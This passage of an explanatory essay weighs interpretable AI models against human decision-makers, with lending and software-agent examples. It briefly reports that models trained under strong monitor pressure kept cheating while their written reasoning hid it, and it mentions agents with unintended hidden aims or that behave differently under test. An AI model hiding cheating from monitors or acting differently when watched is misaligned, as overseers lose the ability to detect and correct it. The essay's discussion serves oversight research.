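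A company can also give up accuracy without getting a model that people understand better. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people could predict a model's output or name its most important input, using readable and black-box models in two public-policy settings. Participants understood some black boxes, when given explanations, as well as they understood the supposedly readable models, and extra information sometimes confused them. A lender that gives up some accuracy for a points table should check that its staff can use the table correctly.

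### A language model with most of its connections removed

Language is one of the domains where simple models failed, so a readable language model has to be an unusual kind of neural network. In the most thorough attempt, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. A zero weight is a missing connection, so each neuron connects to only a few others, and training is less able to spread one concept over many neurons.

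The method changes one step of ordinary training. After each adjustment of the weights, the program keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. Training starts with all the weights in use, and the program gradually keeps fewer, until only about one weight in a thousand is left in the sparsest models.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks to test whether the resulting models were easier to understand. In each task, a model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they froze as many parts of the model as they could at their average activity while it still performed well. The parts left unfrozen are the circuit for that task. At equal performance, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models.

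One task is closing a string. In Python, a programmer can open a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark and must close it with the same one. The circuit for this has 12 nodes, which are single neurons or channels, and 9 edges, which are the weights connecting them. It works in two steps:

1. An early block of neurons reads the opening mark and produces two signals. One is positive for either kind of quotation mark, so it shows where a mark is. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it shows which kind it is.
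2. Several layers later, an attention head uses the "where" signal to find the opening mark and copies the "which" signal from there to the end of the text. A positive value makes the model write a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

The model still closed strings almost perfectly when Gao and colleagues froze everything outside the circuit, but its performance collapsed when they removed only the circuit. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network in total, only 9 of which belong to the circuit. The researchers needed roughly one researcher-day for each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand.

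Researchers can use an explanation this detailed to predict failures. Another circuit determines whether a list of lists needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and long lists did make the model close with too few brackets. They caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability, so building a readable model can help reveal faults in models that nobody can read.

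Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary model of equal capability, both to train and to run. If the same ratio held at the frontier, a training run that now costs $100 million would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion. A repair to the payment system that now costs $2 in computing would cost between $200 and $2,000, and at the upper end it might be cheaper to hire an engineer.

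Some of this inefficiency comes from immature methods. Many neurons in the sparse models go dead during training, for example, and better software could use the hardware more efficiently. The rest is harder to remove, because current chips multiply full matrices far faster than they handle scattered single weights. The researchers write that sparse models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". Larger sparse models did combine capability and readability better than smaller ones, but the team has not managed to keep models readable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights. In the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao describes having to train a new readable model as a downside, which his team accepts because the circuits come out so clean. One of his team's alternatives is to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary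 one, with links between the two, and use it to study one important behaviour such as deception, which would yield a partial explanation.

### How much of a sparse model people can read

Sparse training still doesn't produce a model that people understand completely. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiments on other tasks and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. He then tried to extract a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a man's name with "is" and a woman's name with "when". The original model doesn't do this, but the extraction method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with over 95% accuracy. A sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. The method can therefore assemble a circuit that the model doesn't use. Drori attributes this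 to how the researchers pruned the model, not to sparse training itself, but the 16-fold figure came from the same method and needs checking with a better one.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked what share of a model's individual weights people can understand. They sampled nonzero weights from four small models, two sparse and two ordinary, set each weight to zero in turn, and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed. A language model then proposed a short rule for when each weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". A weight passed only if its rule accounted for at least three quarters of the weight's effect, applied to no more than half of the text, and kept working on text the language model had not seen.

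In Gao and colleagues' sparse model, 15% of the sampled weights passed reliably, and in the other sparse model 9.6% did, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in the two ordinary models. Sparse training clearly helps, but about 85% of the remaining weights in the better model still lack a dependable description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim expect that a richer language for writing rules would raise the pass rate. Their rules refer only to nearby words, so they can't describe a weight that matters when, for example, a sentence is about a person. Even a passing rule specifies only when a weight matters, not what it computes, so having rules for every weight would still fall short of full interpretability.

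### Cheaper models that people can partly read

Two newer designs lose far less accuracy and capability because they make only part of the model readable. The first, from *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026), restricts the signals that pass between parts of the model and leaves the weights alone. Before each block of ordinary neurons, the model must convert its current state into a short list of active features drawn from a very large fixed set. The neurons receive only that list, so no hidden signal can influence them. Storing such a large set for every layer would normally take too much memory, so the model calculates each feature from its index number when needed.

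Mack and colleagues put the "interpretability tax" at 8 to 14 times the compute needed to train an ordinary model of similar capability. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, needed 6.7 times as much training text as its ordinary counterpart. Its faster version also took about 1.2 times as long to process each piece of text, which brings the total to about 8 times the compute. The attention heads remain as hard to interpret as before, and when the team placed the same restriction in front of them, the features became harder to interpret.

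*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, August 2026) describes a larger model, Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs. The model has 8 billion parameters and an extra layer just before the output that turns its internal state into a weighted sum of at most 160 concepts. Up to 32 of these come from a library of more than 33,000 labelled concepts, and the rest are unlabelled. Because the output is a simple sum, anyone can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to the next word.

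The extra layer makes up only 4% of the parameters. Madsen and colleagues measured how much it reduces capability by training pairs of smaller models, with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of computing budgets. The reduction was small and stayed the same as the models grew. But this trend comes from small models, and Steerling-8B itself did slightly worse than it predicted, with a loss of 2.72 instead of 2.61. The company also had to label more than a trillion word-pieces of training text with concepts, an expense that ordinary developers don't have.

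Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests, about a tenth below the mean of six earlier open models of similar size, whose averages ranged from 48.2% to 67.3%. The result is respectable because those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing, but all six are far weaker than a frontier model in late 2026.

Madsen and colleagues write that "we do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable". Everything before the concept layer is an ordinary, opaque large neural network. If an agent built this way deleted a file full of customer records, and its output traced back mainly to the concept "removing temporary data", an engineer would know which concept drove the command but not why the network activated it for that file. By the company's own measure, the concept layer accounts for only about 88% of a prediction, and that share includes the unlabelled concepts.

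| Design | Largest model | What people can read | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, few weights | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Whole circuits for simple tasks | 100 to 1,000 times the computing, for training and use |
| Mack and colleagues, few active features | 1.3 billion parameters | The inputs to each block of neurons | 8 to 14 times the training cost |
| Madsen and colleagues, concept layer | 8 billion parameters | The concepts that add up to each output | 4% of the parameters, a small loss of accuracy, and labelled training text |

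The figures in the table fell a hundredfold in nine months, but they aren't directly comparable because the designs with lower figures make less of the model readable. Barez and colleagues survey several other designs and find that none makes a model's computation completely understandable. They also describe an earlier attempt that shows why it is difficult to make only one part of a model readable. It used a special kind of neuron that was encouraged to respond to a single concept. Many neurons did become easier to read, but training packed the remaining concepts into faint signals, which a later layer amplified again.

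### The price of keeping written reasoning informative

A rule can require much less than a readable network. It can require developers to keep a model's written reasoning informative enough for a second model, called a monitor, to check for signs of cheating or deception. The written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but developers can already estimate how much accuracy or capability is lost by keeping it useful to a monitor.

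OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) set out 13 tests of how well a monitor can predict facts about a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a coding task. The researchers trained models of different sizes, the largest with a hundred times the computing of the smallest, and varied how long each one reasoned. A small model that reasoned at length could match the ability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and its longer text made its behaviour easier to predict. A developer can therefore make oversight easier by running a smaller model for longer. OpenAI calls the extra computing this takes a "monitorability tax", and uses the same term for the small amount of ability the developer gives up by not spending that computing on longer reasoning in the larger model.

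Developers who want a model's written reasoning to stay informative also have to forgo some improvement during training. An earlier OpenAI paper, *CoT Monitoring*, found that lightly rewarding reasoning that a monitor approved of could make models more capable and better behaved. When developers pushed harder, the models kept cheating, but their written reasoning no longer revealed it. OpenAI says it aims to avoid putting strong pressure of this kind on written reasoning, and that it will publish monitorability results in the reports that accompany new frontier models.

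These measurements have limits. OpenAI trained each model in the series only once, and one was a clear outlier. The ability tests covered only mathematics, science and coding. The comparison also leaves out waiting time, which matters to a company whose payment system is down. Still, if the smaller model used three times as much computing, the $2 repair would cost $6.

### What the lender and the agent's owner would pay

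A lender can estimate what a readable model would cost it by adding the losses from extra bad loans, the profit forgone on good applicants it refuses, and the cost of developing the model, then subtracting the losses it avoids because someone read the model and removed a fault.

Suppose a lender handles 20,000 loan applications a year, and a readable model is half a percentage point less accurate than an opaque one, which means 100 more wrong decisions. If 50 of them are bad loans that lose $5,000 each, and 50 are refusals of good loans that would have earned $800 each, the errors cost the lender $290,000 a year, before counting development costs and avoided losses. The lender's accounts would not include the harm to the 50 people refused loans they would have repaid.

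A half-point gap in accuracy may be due to chance. If the lender tests a model on 10,000 past applicants and it is right about 80% of the time, its true accuracy could easily be 0.8 points higher or lower. Comparing the two models on the same applicants reduces the uncertainty, but often not enough to show that the black box is better. The lender should also test both on loans made after the training records end, because a model that relies on patterns that held only in the old data will do worse on the newer loans.

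Rudin has proposed two rules that fit this situation. The stricter one would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The milder one would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The evidence from tabular data supports the stricter rule for a lender that uses ordinary application forms. If the lender also scores free text or years of raw bank transactions, Crook and colleagues' objection becomes more serious, because people may be unable to express the useful patterns as readable inputs. The milder rule would then show the regulator how much accuracy would be lost under a ban before it imposed one.

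The company that runs the software agent can't do the same calculation, because it has no readable agent to compare with its own. The sparse models do much simpler tasks, such as closing strings and counting brackets. Under a strict rule, the company would go back to engineers and conventional software. It would pay the difference in cost, and some work would go undone.

Someone who fears that such agents might have hidden aims can object that this argument considers only the work lost under a ban. If an agent could cause a disaster, keeping it away from payment systems might be worth losing that work. Developers have also spent far less on readable models than on opaque ones, and a ban would give them a reason to spend more. Both points are fair and support a ban on particular dangerous uses, but the company would still have no readable agent to repair its payment system.

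Requiring the agent to be only partly interpretable is affordable by comparison. A company might well pay $6 instead of $2 for a repair if its engineers could then follow the agent's reasoning. Requiring a concept layer would add little to the running cost, but only a developer training a new model could meet the requirement, and nobody has yet shown that the design works in a frontier-sized model.

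## How the demand compares with what is asked of people

A loan officer who refuses an applicant usually has to give a reason, and an engineer who deletes customer records certainly does. Nobody asks either for a complete account of how their brain reached the decision. Anyone who demands such an account from a scoring model or a software agent should be able to say why the machine has to meet a stricter standard than the person it replaces. Hinton thought people mostly make up their explanations when pressed. Psychologists have tested that idea for nearly fifty years and found that people report some parts of their decisions much better than others.

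### When people get their own reasons wrong

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes experiments that both sides still argue over. In one, interviewers in a shop showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality. People picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position when giving their reasons. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone said no.

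In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name things such as a detergent. Learning the pairs raised the share of answers that the researchers were trying to prompt, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. When asked why they had said Tide, students replied that it was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

A third experiment is closer to a lender's work. Half the students watched an interview in which a teacher with a European accent behaved warmly, and half watched one in which he behaved coldly. Most who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students denied that their opinion of him had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version claimed instead that these features had made them dislike him. A loan officer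 who dislikes an applicant might likewise come to see an ordinary debt as alarming, and sincerely report that the debt was the reason for the decision.

People also named causes that had made no difference. When a power saw ran outside a room where students were watching a film, 55% of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film, but the noise had no detectable effect on the ratings. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people don't observe how they reach a decision but infer a plausible cause and report that, so they are right when the true cause is obvious.

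In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time. The figure was no higher than 26% even when it included everyone who said afterwards that they had noticed.

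Independent raters found the reasons people gave for these swapped faces as detailed, emotional and confident as their reasons for real choices. Some people cited a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked the blonde woman. Others cited something true only of their original choice, such as a smile, so they were still giving their real reason. The experiment shows that people can confidently give a reason that played no part in their decision. It doesn't show how often this happens when the stakes are higher, and a loan officer would probably notice if a refused application came back marked as approved.

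Sometimes people can't give any reason for their judgements. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in the 1960s that we can know more than we can tell. Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't say how they do it. An experienced loan officer may be rightly uneasy about an application without being able to point to anything wrong with it. An employer who let staff act only on judgements they could fully explain would lose the benefit of some of their skill.

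### What people can report accurately

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had mostly chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also accepted that their studies could not show that people are never right, and that some shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

In 1980, the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon proposed that people can accurately report what they are attending to while they do a task, for example by thinking aloud as they solve a puzzle. If someone later asks them about a cause they never attended to, they have to guess. *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) developed this idea into conditions for a fair test of such reports. Researchers should ask about what actually drove the decision, ask as soon as possible, and give people the same cues they had when they decided.

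By that standard, Newell and Shanks argue, the stockings experiment addressed the wrong question. Shoppers usually look at items from left to right. Suppose they compare each pair with the one before and prefer the later pair if it seems no worse. If the stockings are identical, they will always choose the right-most pair. The shoppers would then be right to say they chose on quality, because position affected only the order in which they looked. They compare the shoppers to a woman who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her.

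Newell and Shanks found little convincing evidence of unconscious influence in the areas of decision research they reviewed, though Sher and Winkielman (2014) reply that the review understates it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also defends the shoppers, arguing that sceptics confuse the process of deciding with what triggers it.

These criticisms rebut the charge that the shoppers invented their reasons, but they don't make the shoppers' answers more useful to an overseer. A shopkeeper who wants to know why the right-hand pair sells best needs to learn about the effect of position, which no shopper could have reported. Similarly, a refused applicant who wants to know whether their accent counted against them is asking about a cause, and the loan officer's honest memory of thinking about debt doesn't settle that question.

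Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested people's accounts of their own choices under conditions more favourable to accuracy. In two of their studies, each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent, described by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then stated how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these weights with those estimated from the choices. The average correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in the other. In a third study, which used real films instead of homes, it was 0.57.

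About half the participants in the housing studies used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but even without them the average correlations were 0.75 and 0.82. The researchers described the housing task to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of only 0.44.

Morris and colleagues also checked whether people were inferring their weights from their choices, as an outsider could. They showed each participant's choices to a second person and paid that person to estimate the weights accurately. The observers' estimates had average correlations of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below those of the people who had made the choices. People therefore seem to have some knowledge of their own decisions that others lack.

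Participants were less good at describing how they had combined the attributes, such as whether they had looked at only the most important one. Between 35% and 47% got this fully right, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits the researchers measured predicted it, including how insightful people thought they were about themselves.

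The older and newer findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of influence. Morris and colleagues asked about attributes that were listed on the screen, and told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose. Nisbett and Wilson asked about influences that people had no reason to notice. A loan officer can probably say whether debt mattered more than income, but can't be sure that the applicant's accent had no effect.

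### The argument against a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, use the weaknesses of human explanation to argue against asking more of machines. Their argument can be set out in five steps:

1. When judges, doctors and loan officers explain a decision, they give reasons. They don't describe the mental processes that produced it, and they couldn't.
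2. People accept such reasons as good enough, even for decisions about someone's liberty or health.
3. How much explanation is due should depend on what is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine decides.
4. Machines can give reasons of the same kind.
5. Therefore, unless there is some special justification, a rule should not demand more than this from machines.

Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to an explanation but object to rules that require a view of a system's inner workings. They cite a 2018 report by a House of Lords committee, which thought it unacceptable to use any AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless the system could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might mean delaying the use of neural networks for some purposes.

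Zerilli and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three levels at which people can explain behaviour: physics and chemistry, how the parts of a system work together, and beliefs and desires. Suppose Mary stays at home on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving to buy a house. Her friends learn everything they want to know from this explanation, and would learn less from an account of billions of neurons. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of automated decisions should aim for the same level. A car insurer's system could, for example, list the factors that raised a driver's predicted risk of an accident, and show that driving less at night would have earned a cheaper policy.

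They support the first step with examples from the courts. A judge may state how much weight each factor received in deciding a sentence, but nobody can observe how the judge arrived at those weights. Appeal courts seldom overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible. A judge may also settle on a fair outcome first and then look for precedents to justify it. Morris and colleagues' results suggest that people know more about how they weigh factors than these examples imply, but nobody has shown that people can give a complete account of a decision, so the first step holds.

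The second step is weaker, because the fact that people accept reasons doesn't prove the reasons are good enough. Zerilli and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which people were more willing to let a stranger jump a photocopier queue if the stranger added "because I have to make copies", which isn't a real reason. If people are so easily satisfied, a reformer could conclude that judges and loan officers should face more scrutiny, rather than that machines should face less.

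According to *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, society generally expects someone to explain a decision when it affects somebody else, there is something to gain from knowing whether it was wrong, and there is some reason to suspect an error. Newly qualified doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, while experienced doctors mostly don't, because they make fewer mistakes and their time is more valuable. The law doesn't simply accept the reasons people give. A maker of dangerous products may have to pay for injuries whatever its reasons were. In some discrimination cases, such as those about jobs or housing, statistics showing that a process excludes one group are enough to oblige the decision-maker to explain it.

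No profession in these examples has to meet a standard anything like full interpretability. When the law does require a person to explain a decision, the explanation usually has to show whether and how certain factors affected the outcome. The same report recommended in 2017 that AI systems meet a similar standard for the time being, and left open whether they should later meet a different one.

### Reasons to ask more of machines

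Philosophers who defend a stricter standard for algorithms point to the Lion Air crash of October 2018, which killed 189 people. Software on the Boeing 737 Max relied on a single sensor, which was faulty, and pushed the aircraft's nose down. In Dennett's terms, the software "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. That explanation would not have helped anyone prevent the next crash, because investigators needed to know that the design depended on one sensor. People also bear more responsibility for how a machine works than for how a judge's brain works, because engineers choose the machine's design.

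The example shows that reasons like those people give are sometimes not enough, but it is much weaker support for requiring full interpretability. The investigators needed a partial explanation, one fact about one part of the aircraft, and they could find it because engineers had written the software's rules.

The same philosophers also dispute that machines can always give reasons like ours. An image-recognition network may combine the colours of many pixels into a quantity for which people have no word. Any reason stated in ordinary language would then be an approximation, and nobody could be sure that it matched what the network did. This objection to the fourth step is sound for such networks but weaker for a credit model whose inputs are income, debt and missed payments. The proposed remedy is to explain such a network through its inner design, but this cannot yet be done fully for large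 networks, so someone has to check the approximate reasons instead.

A better argument for asking more of machines is that people share a psychology. When a loan officer says "too much debt", a listener can presume that the officer also knows what debts are and why missed payments are a bad sign. The toy network can produce the same reason for one applicant and then raise another's score for missing more payments. A doctor, unlike the pneumonia models, would probably have connected the low death rate among asthmatics with their intensive care. An overseer can therefore infer less from a single reason about how a machine will treat the next case than from the same reason given by a person.

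People overrate this advantage, however. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes three experiments in which Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and colleagues found that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. The researchers think this happens because people imagine how they would make a decision themselves, assume that a judge or doctor does much the same, and so wrongly believe they understand a process that is hidden from them.

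Not every study finds that the public wants a double standard. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, ran two experiments with 200 people each, using descriptions of bail decisions based on real cases from Florida. Participants expected whoever made or advised on the decision to justify it, whether that was a person or an AI system. Public opinion is a poor guide to the right standard in any case. If a legislature asks more of machines only because they seem stranger than people, it is basing the law on the illusion that Bonezzi and colleagues found. But the psychology people share is still real. The observers in Morris and colleagues' housing study had never met the people whose choices they saw, yet after seeing 100 choices they estimated fairly well how much weight those people gave each factor.

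A person can also be questioned, dismissed, fined or imprisoned, and so has reason to take care. Zerilli and colleagues answer that people need such threats only because their motives can lead them astray, and that a machine without motives needs no threats. That answer was reasonable for the scoring tools of 2019 but is much less convincing for a frontier agent, because training may have given it aims nobody intended. Courts can punish the company that built or used the agent, which gives the company reason to be careful but doesn't reveal such aims.

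### One error in every copy

People make different mistakes, whereas copies of a model all make the same ones. Suppose the lender's 20,000 applications a year come equally from two districts whose residents repay equally well, and 40 loan officers handle 500 each. The proper refusal rate is 20%, but one officer has an unnoticed dislike of the eastern district and refuses 25% of its applicants. He sees 250 eastern applicants a year and wrongly refuses about 12 of them. A model with the same bias that replaced all 40 officers would wrongly refuse 500 a year.

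A refused applicant who dealt with the biased officer could reapply and would probably get a different officer. The model would give the same answer to a second application, even at another lender that had bought it. Zerilli and colleagues reply that some human decisions also affect many people, such as a supreme court's rulings, which bind a whole country, and that high stakes call for more transparency whoever decides. This is true, but a supreme court has several judges who can disagree with one another, unlike copies of a model.

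The lack of disagreement between copies of the software agent also weakens the usual safeguard of having a colleague check the work. A second engineer may catch the first one's mistake because they have different habits and experience, but a second copy of the agent could miss the same mistake as the first. If thousands of companies use the same agent, a fault that makes it delete a certain kind of file could affect many of them on the same day.

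In the lender's example, the model's bias is at least far easier to find than the officer's. With 250 applicants from each district, an unbiased officer's refusal rates would differ by five percentage points or more about one year in six by chance, so a gap of that size in the biased officer's records would not be good evidence of bias. With the model's 10,000 applicants from each district, chance would rarely produce a gap of much more than one point, so a five-point gap would be hard to attribute to chance.

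### What inspectors can do with a machine

An inspector can test a scoring model for bias by changing only the address on an application, or any other entry, and seeing whether the result changes. The inspector can't test a loan officer this way, because the officer would remember the first application. Matched applications can be sent to different officers, but any difference in their decisions might be due to the officers rather than the address. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued in 2018 that algorithms could for this reason make discrimination much easier to prove, provided that the law requires companies to keep the data and records needed to examine them.

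An agent is harder to re-run, but engineers can restore the company's files to their state before the deletion, change one line of the instructions and start the agent again. Its behaviour may vary between runs even with identical instructions, so they would need to repeat each version several times. They would also have to make sure that the agent did not behave differently because it recognised a test. An employee's right to privacy would forbid many such experiments, even if someone knew how to perform them.

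It is therefore reasonable to require more of AI systems than of people where companies can provide it without excessive burden. This justifies a stricter standard better than the belief that human decisions are transparent. It also limits the standard to what companies can supply, such as tests and records, which excludes a complete explanation of a frontier model because nobody can supply one.

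American experience with government agencies is a warning against demanding ever more explanation. Expert agencies regulate matters that judges and legislators struggle to follow. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) quotes Justice John Paul Stevens as saying that when he got confused, he went with the agency. In response, American law required agencies to give reasons, keep records and publish information. These duties made individual decisions easier to review, but as they accumulated, they made government as a whole slower and harder to understand. One agency recently took three years to change a single number, the limit for fine particles in the air. It had to process 700,000 comments and published a 200-page preamble.

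Caputo thinks AI could help overseers search such records and test the assumptions behind a decision. Under his proposal, agencies would document each AI system's purpose, testing and changes, and courts would give more weight to decisions if the agency had properly audited its systems. More speculatively, he suggests that progress in interpretability and related fields may one day allow kinds of checking "impossible with human administrators". That would be a reason to hold machines to a higher standard than people, but a rule written now can't rely on methods researchers haven't developed yet.

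### What to ask of the lender and the agent

Patients trust surgeons and defendants submit to judges whose minds nobody can read, so it can be reasonable to trust a decision-maker without a full explanation. But the comparison doesn't show that an explanation as good as a person's is enough for a machine, because reasons are only part of what makes people trustworthy. An employer also relies on an employee's training and record, the threat of dismissal, and a rough knowledge of how people behave. A machine that gives equally good reasons may lack some of these safeguards, and a rule has to make up for the missing ones.

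| What an overseer can do | Loan officer | Scoring model | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for reasons | Fairly reliable on factors the officer was attending to | Exact if the model is small and readable, otherwise approximate | Fluent, but may not match the real cause |
| Repeat a case with one fact changed | Spoiled by memory | Quick and exact | Possible, but slow and needs several runs |
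| Examine the inner workings | Impossible in any useful detail | Possible for readable models | Possible only in small part |
| Punish mistakes | The officer | The lender | The companies that built or use the agent |

A well-run bank already expects its loan officers to give the main reasons for each refusal and keep a record that a colleague can review. A rule for the lender can start with the same requirements and add tests that no officer could undergo, such as re-running refused applications with one fact changed and comparing refusal rates across all applicants. If a readable model is accurate enough, the lender can meet a still stricter standard, and it should not be excused from doing so because no loan officer could.

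Companies usually give a newly hired engineer limited access, have someone review the work, and relax these limits as the engineer builds up a record. The owner of an AI agent should start from the same approach but supervise the agent more closely, because the reasons it gives are a weaker guide to what it will do next, and another agent reviewing its work may miss the same faults if both run on the same model. A good record also counts for less after an update, since the developer may have changed how the agent behaves, so the owner should treat each new version as a new employee.

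## Choosing an explanation that fits the purpose

An applicant refused a loan may want to know whether an error in her records caused the refusal, or what to do before she applies again. A regulator wants to know whether the lender treats some groups unfairly, and an engineer wants to know why a software agent deleted a file. An explanation that helps one of these people may be useless to the others, so whether it is complete enough depends on what someone needs to do with it.

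A map also has to fit its purpose. The London Underground map straightens the lines and distorts the distances, which helps passengers find their way, as Sullivan (2024) points out in *SIDEs*. Engineers planning a new tunnel could not use it. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, recalls a Jorge Luis Borges story about a map as large as the empire it depicts, which later generations find useless. He also repeats a legend about Alfred Korzybski, who wrote that the map is not the territory. According to the legend, soldiers under his command in the First World War were killed by a machine gun that was missing from their map. The map could have left out many other details and still served them if it had shown the gun.

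### Naming the aim first

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that people who call for interpretability usually want it for the sake of something else, such as justifying decisions or preventing discrimination. She objects that focusing on interpretability treats "one possible solution as the problem itself". People could instead name their aim and look for the best way to achieve it, which may not involve interpreting the model at all. For example, a regulator worried about discrimination can compare refusal rates across groups.

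Explaining how a model works also does not justify its answer. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Pedeferri (2021) quotes her comparing this to a person who explains an answer by describing how their neurons are firing.

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote similarly argues that opacity in medical AI is a problem to the extent that it undermines efforts to make sure a model works on new patients and to help doctors and models make good decisions together. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models* reports a 2022 discussion in which Finale Doshi-Velez and Boris Babic, two researchers who disagree about much else, both said that people put too much value on mechanistic explanations. Patients take prescription drugs without knowing how they work in the body, because they trust drug regulators.

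Krishnan's advice is hardest to follow when nobody can fully spell out the aim. Doshi-Velez and Been Kim argued in 2017 that these are the cases where people need explanations. An aircraft's collision-avoidance system can do without one, because engineers have defined its job precisely and tested it thoroughly. But nobody can list every way a lending model might be unfair, so nobody can test for them all. Someone who sees how the model reaches its scores may notice a fault that the tests missed, as doctors did when they read the pneumonia model's curve for asthma.

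A rule-maker can accept both arguments. The rule should require direct evidence that the system meets its aim when people can state that aim precisely. When they can't, an explanation can help them recognise a problem they could not have described beforehand. This is a good reason to prefer a readable model for the lender, but a weaker reason to demand a complete account of the agent, because people can recognise a problem only in an account they can understand.

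### Six purposes and what each requires

| Purpose | Who needs the explanation | What it must contain | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contesting a decision | The refused applicant, an adviser or a court | The facts the model used about this person, and which of them decided the outcome | How training set the weights; how the model treats very different applicants |
| Changing the outcome next time | The refused applicant | Changes this person can make that would bring approval, and how long the lender will honour them | Causes the person can't change |
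| Finding a fault | The engineer | What caused the failure, precisely enough to reproduce it and repair it | Parts that played no role in the failure; plain language |
| Checking for discrimination | The regulator or the lender's compliance staff | Outcomes for each group, and the effect of inputs that may stand in for race, sex or origin | The reasons for most individual decisions |
| Deciding when to overrule | The loan officer, or the engineer supervising the agent | Signs that the model handles this kind of case badly, and what will happen if nobody steps in | How it handles routine cases |
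| Looking for hidden aims | The developer's safety staff or an outside auditor | Evidence about behaviour that might appear only in rare situations | Very little, if the auditor wants a guarantee |

How accurate an explanation must be also depends on its purpose. Sullivan notes that an engineer removing faults or biases from a model may manage with an explanation that is probably right, because she can test it and discard it if it fails. A refused applicant wants the actual reason she was refused, and can't run such tests. Sullivan adds that one explanation can serve several purposes, but must then meet a considerably higher standard.

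For some purposes, facts about what a model is about to do are more useful than an explanation of its reasoning. Suppose an AI agent asks permission to run a command that deletes 4,000 old payment records, and the supervising engineer has about a minute to decide. She needs to know which records would be deleted, whether a backup exists and whether the task called for deleting anything. A diagram of the network activity behind the command would take longer to read and probably wouldn't change her decision.

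None of the six purposes is to learn about the world, but people easily slip from explaining a model to drawing conclusions about its subject. An explanation can be perfectly faithful to a model that is wrong about its subject. Oh and Jin argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even an accurate model with a faithful explanation can only suggest hypotheses about how the world works, which researchers must check by other means. For example, a faithful explanation of the pneumonia models would have wrongly suggested that asthma protects patients.

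### Counterfactual explanations

Suppose the lender has replaced its network with a formula that anyone can read:

score = 0.04 × income in thousands of dollars − 0.5 × missed payments + 0.1 × years at current address − 1

The lender approves anyone who scores zero or more. An applicant earns $30,000, has missed two payments and has lived at her address for three years. Her score is 1.2 − 1.0 + 0.3 − 1 = −0.5, so the lender refuses her application.

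She is 0.5 short. Dividing that by each weight gives three counterfactual explanations, each a single change that would have got her the loan:

- an income of $42,500, which is $12,500 more;
- one missed payment instead of two;
- eight years at her address instead of three.

Combinations work too, such as $7,500 more income and two more years at the address.

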